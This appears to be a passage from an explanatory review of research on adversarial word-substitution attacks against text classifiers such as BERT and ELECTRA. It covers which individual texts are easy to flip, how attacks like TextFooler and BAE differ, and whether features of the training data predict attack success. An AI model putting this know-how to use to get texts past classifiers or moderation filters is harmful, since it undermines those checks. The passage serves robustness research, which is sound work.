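The rules of an attack can also make text length appear to affect its success. OASIS limits changes to 10% of the words, which allows two changes in a 20-word review and 21 in a 215-word one. A minimum sentence similarity is close to a limit of this kind, since Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words accounted for 94% of the variation in average sentence similarity across their classification results. Under either rule, long texts may look easier to attack simply because the attack can make more edits.

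### How easy a single text is to attack

Two texts of the same length in the same dataset can differ greatly in how easily an attack flips them. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, defined this difference formally. For a text x and a classifier F, they measure the smallest change that flips the label:

δ = min G(x, x′), over all x′ in A with F(x′) ≠ F(x)

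Here δ is the smallest distance G between a text and an altered version that fools the classifier, where A is the set of altered texts that the attack's rules allow. G can be, for example, 1 minus the similarity of the two texts' sentence vectors. Raina and Gales used TextFooler as the attack and called a text attackable if δ was below 0.15, robust if it was above 0.35, and neither if it was in between. In practice, an attack gives only an upper estimate of δ, because its search can miss smaller changes.

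Running an attack on every text is slow, and the classifier's confidence seems an obvious way to predict which texts are vulnerable. If a classifier rates a review positive with a probability of 55%, a small change to the text should be enough to flip the label. Raina and Gales tested this idea by attacking ELECTRA, a transformer similar to BERT, on SST-2 film reviews and on tweets sorted into six emotions.

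They compared confidence with a trained detector. For each of three other models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), they trained a small neural network that took the model's internal vector for a text and predicted whether TextFooler could flip the text's predicted label with a small change. They combined the three predictions for new texts, without using ELECTRA. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

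| Texts to find | Dataset | ELECTRA's confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on ELECTRA | Film reviews | 0.244 | 0.461 |
| Attackable on ELECTRA | Tweets | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable on all four models | Film reviews | 0.103 | 0.281 |
| Attackable on all four models | Tweets | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Robust on ELECTRA | Film reviews | 0.448 | 0.476 |
| Robust on ELECTRA | Tweets | 0.099 | 0.220 |

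The detector did better in every row, though a score of 0.461 still means many errors. Raina and Gales write that it was best at finding attackable texts in all their settings, but in their results confidence did better on film reviews that were attackable on ELECTRA but not on all three other models, and on tweets that were attackable on ELECTRA alone.

Confidence may be an even poorer guide than the table suggests. Raina and Gales report the best F1 score over all possible cut-offs, and one cut-off simply flags every text. If a share p of the texts is attackable, flagging all of them gives

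F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This equals 0.244 when p is about 14%. Using the other three models' average confidence instead of ELECTRA's gave almost the same score, 0.243. We would expect such similar scores if the best cut-off flagged nearly every review, but they would be a coincidence if confidence were very informative.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

The experiments don't show why confidence predicts so little. One likely reason is that fine-tuned transformers give almost every input very high confidence. RoBERTa's confidence averaged 99% even on shuffled reviews, which leaves little variation to rank texts by.

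An attack's success also depends on how much the allowed replacements can change the classifier's output, which the initial confidence does not measure. BERT was 99% confident that "Perfect performance by the actor" was positive, but replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" flipped the label. A review classified with 70% confidence could survive the same attack if its decisive word has no close synonyms.

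The detector probably learned something about this, since its input was a vector that summarises the text. But the vector's 768 numbers don't correspond to named features, so we can't tell whether the detector relied on vocabulary, length, syntax or something else.

### Different attacks find different texts easy

The detector was trained on TextFooler's results and did not help predict which texts were easy for BAE to attack. On film reviews, the detector and both versions of the confidence measure each scored 0.555. Raina and Gales also ranked the texts by how small a change each attack needed. The rank correlation between TextFooler and BAE, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, was between 0.03 and 0.17 for every model and dataset. For BERT, it was 0.06 on film reviews and 0.07 on tweets.

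Raina and Gales suggest that the rankings differ because each attack allows different edits. A review may have useful synonyms for TextFooler but no gap that BAE can fill with a damaging word, or the reverse. Some of the disagreement may also come from how distance is measured, since TextFooler's measure includes the distance between word vectors and BAE's doesn't.

A further experiment avoids that problem by counting only successes. Against BERT on film reviews, four attacks with their usual rules had these success rates:

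| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% |
| Improved version of the genetic attack | 80.6% |
| PWWS | 78.2% |
| BAE | 63.9% |
| At least one of the four | 96.1% |

If all four attacks succeeded on the same reviews, at least one attack would succeed on 80.7% of the reviews. If their successes were unrelated, that share would be about 99.7%, and only 0.3% of the reviews would survive all four. In fact 3.9% survived, about 13 times as many. So the attacks succeed on partly different texts, as the OASIS experiments also found, but a small group of reviews is hard for all of them. The detector's results also support this, because it kept some ability to find robust film reviews when the attack changed to BAE.

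### Predicting success from the training data

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, tried to predict a classifier's vulnerability to attack before training it. They drew 500 training sets of about 900 texts each from nine public corpora, including AG News, Yelp reviews and questions from bank customers. For each training set they computed 13 features, fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT on it, and measured the average success rate of four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

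They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the success rate from the 13 features.

| Features | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Mean distance between classes, Fisher's ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index, Davies-Bouldin index, number of clusters | How the texts' sentence vectors group together, which is mostly content |
| Number of unique tokens | Vocabulary, which is content but also grows with text length |
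| Average, minimum and maximum number of tokens | Text length, which is structure |
| Number of classes, and two measures of how evenly the labels are distributed | The task, neither content nor structure |
| Error rate of a small character-level CNN | How hard the task is for a weak model |

For BERT, the forest's predictions were off by 3.7 percentage points on average when it was trained on data from other training sets from the same corpora, and by 4.5 points when it was trained only on other corpora. For RoBERTa, the errors were 2.5 and 4.4 points. In one example, a prediction took about 2.5 minutes, while fine-tuning the classifier and running the attacks took 80 minutes.

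The first kind of test is easier than it looks. Training sets from the same corpus have similar features, and Dang and colleagues used one fixed set of test texts per corpus, so the success rates should be similar too. The forest could do well by using the features to identify the corpus and then predicting that corpus's usual success rate. New corpora are a better test, but there are only nine in all, and Yelp and Amazon each appear twice, once with two labels and once with five. A "new" corpus may therefore be nearly the same as one the forest was trained on.

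### Which training features matter

Dang and colleagues measured each feature's influence by shuffling its values among the training sets and checking how much the predictions worsened. For BERT, the most influential features were Fisher's ratio, the Calinski-Harabasz index and the number of unique tokens. Attacks succeeded more often when the training data had more classes, better separation between classes and a smaller vocabulary.

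Well-separated classes go with more successful attacks, which is surprising because they should be easier to tell apart. Perhaps a classifier can then rely on a few telltale words, the dataset artefacts that made CNNs easy to fool, but Dang and colleagues did not test this. They also argue that having more classes makes a classifier less robust because the classes overlap more, which is hard to reconcile with attacks succeeding more often when classes are well separated.

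Part of the confusion may come from features that measure nearly the same thing. Fisher's ratio divides the spread between classes by the spread within them. The Calinski-Harabasz index normally multiplies this ratio by

(N − K) / (K − 1)

where N is the number of texts and K the number of classes. With 900 texts, this factor is 898 for two classes and only 68 for 14, so the index depends heavily on the number of classes. The paper also prints the ratio upside down in its formula for the index, which would make a high value mean poorly separated classes. Either way, the index adds little beyond Fisher's ratio and the number of classes, and its influence can't be credited to class separation alone.

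The influential features tend to describe content, but the study tested little else. Length is the only structural property among the 13 features, and none of them directly measures word order, syntax or style. The vocabulary result may also partly reflect length, because 900 long reviews contain more different words than 900 short questions.

### Prediction and causation

A feature can predict attack success without causing it. If reviews classified into five star ratings are easier to attack than news items classified into four topics, the number of classes will help the random forest predict success, even if the real cause is the reviews' wording. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked such confounding factors and leave causality to future work.

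The attacked texts came from the same corpora as the training texts, so a corpus with long training texts also has long texts under attack. The forest's success is therefore not evidence that the training data made the classifier vulnerable, since the attacked texts might be vulnerable whatever the classifier was trained on. Training BERT on Yelp reviews and attacking its predictions on Amazon reviews, and then the reverse, would begin to separate the effect of the training data from that of the attacked texts.

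Dang and colleagues came closest to an experiment by merging labels. They regrouped the 77 classes of the banking questions and the 22 classes of a set of tweets into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes. This changes the number of classes while keeping the same kind of text, but merging unrelated classes also changes how well separated the classes are. A cleaner experiment would vary one feature within one corpus. For example, it could draw AG News training sets with large and small vocabularies but the same topics, lengths and number of texts, and attack the same test items each time.
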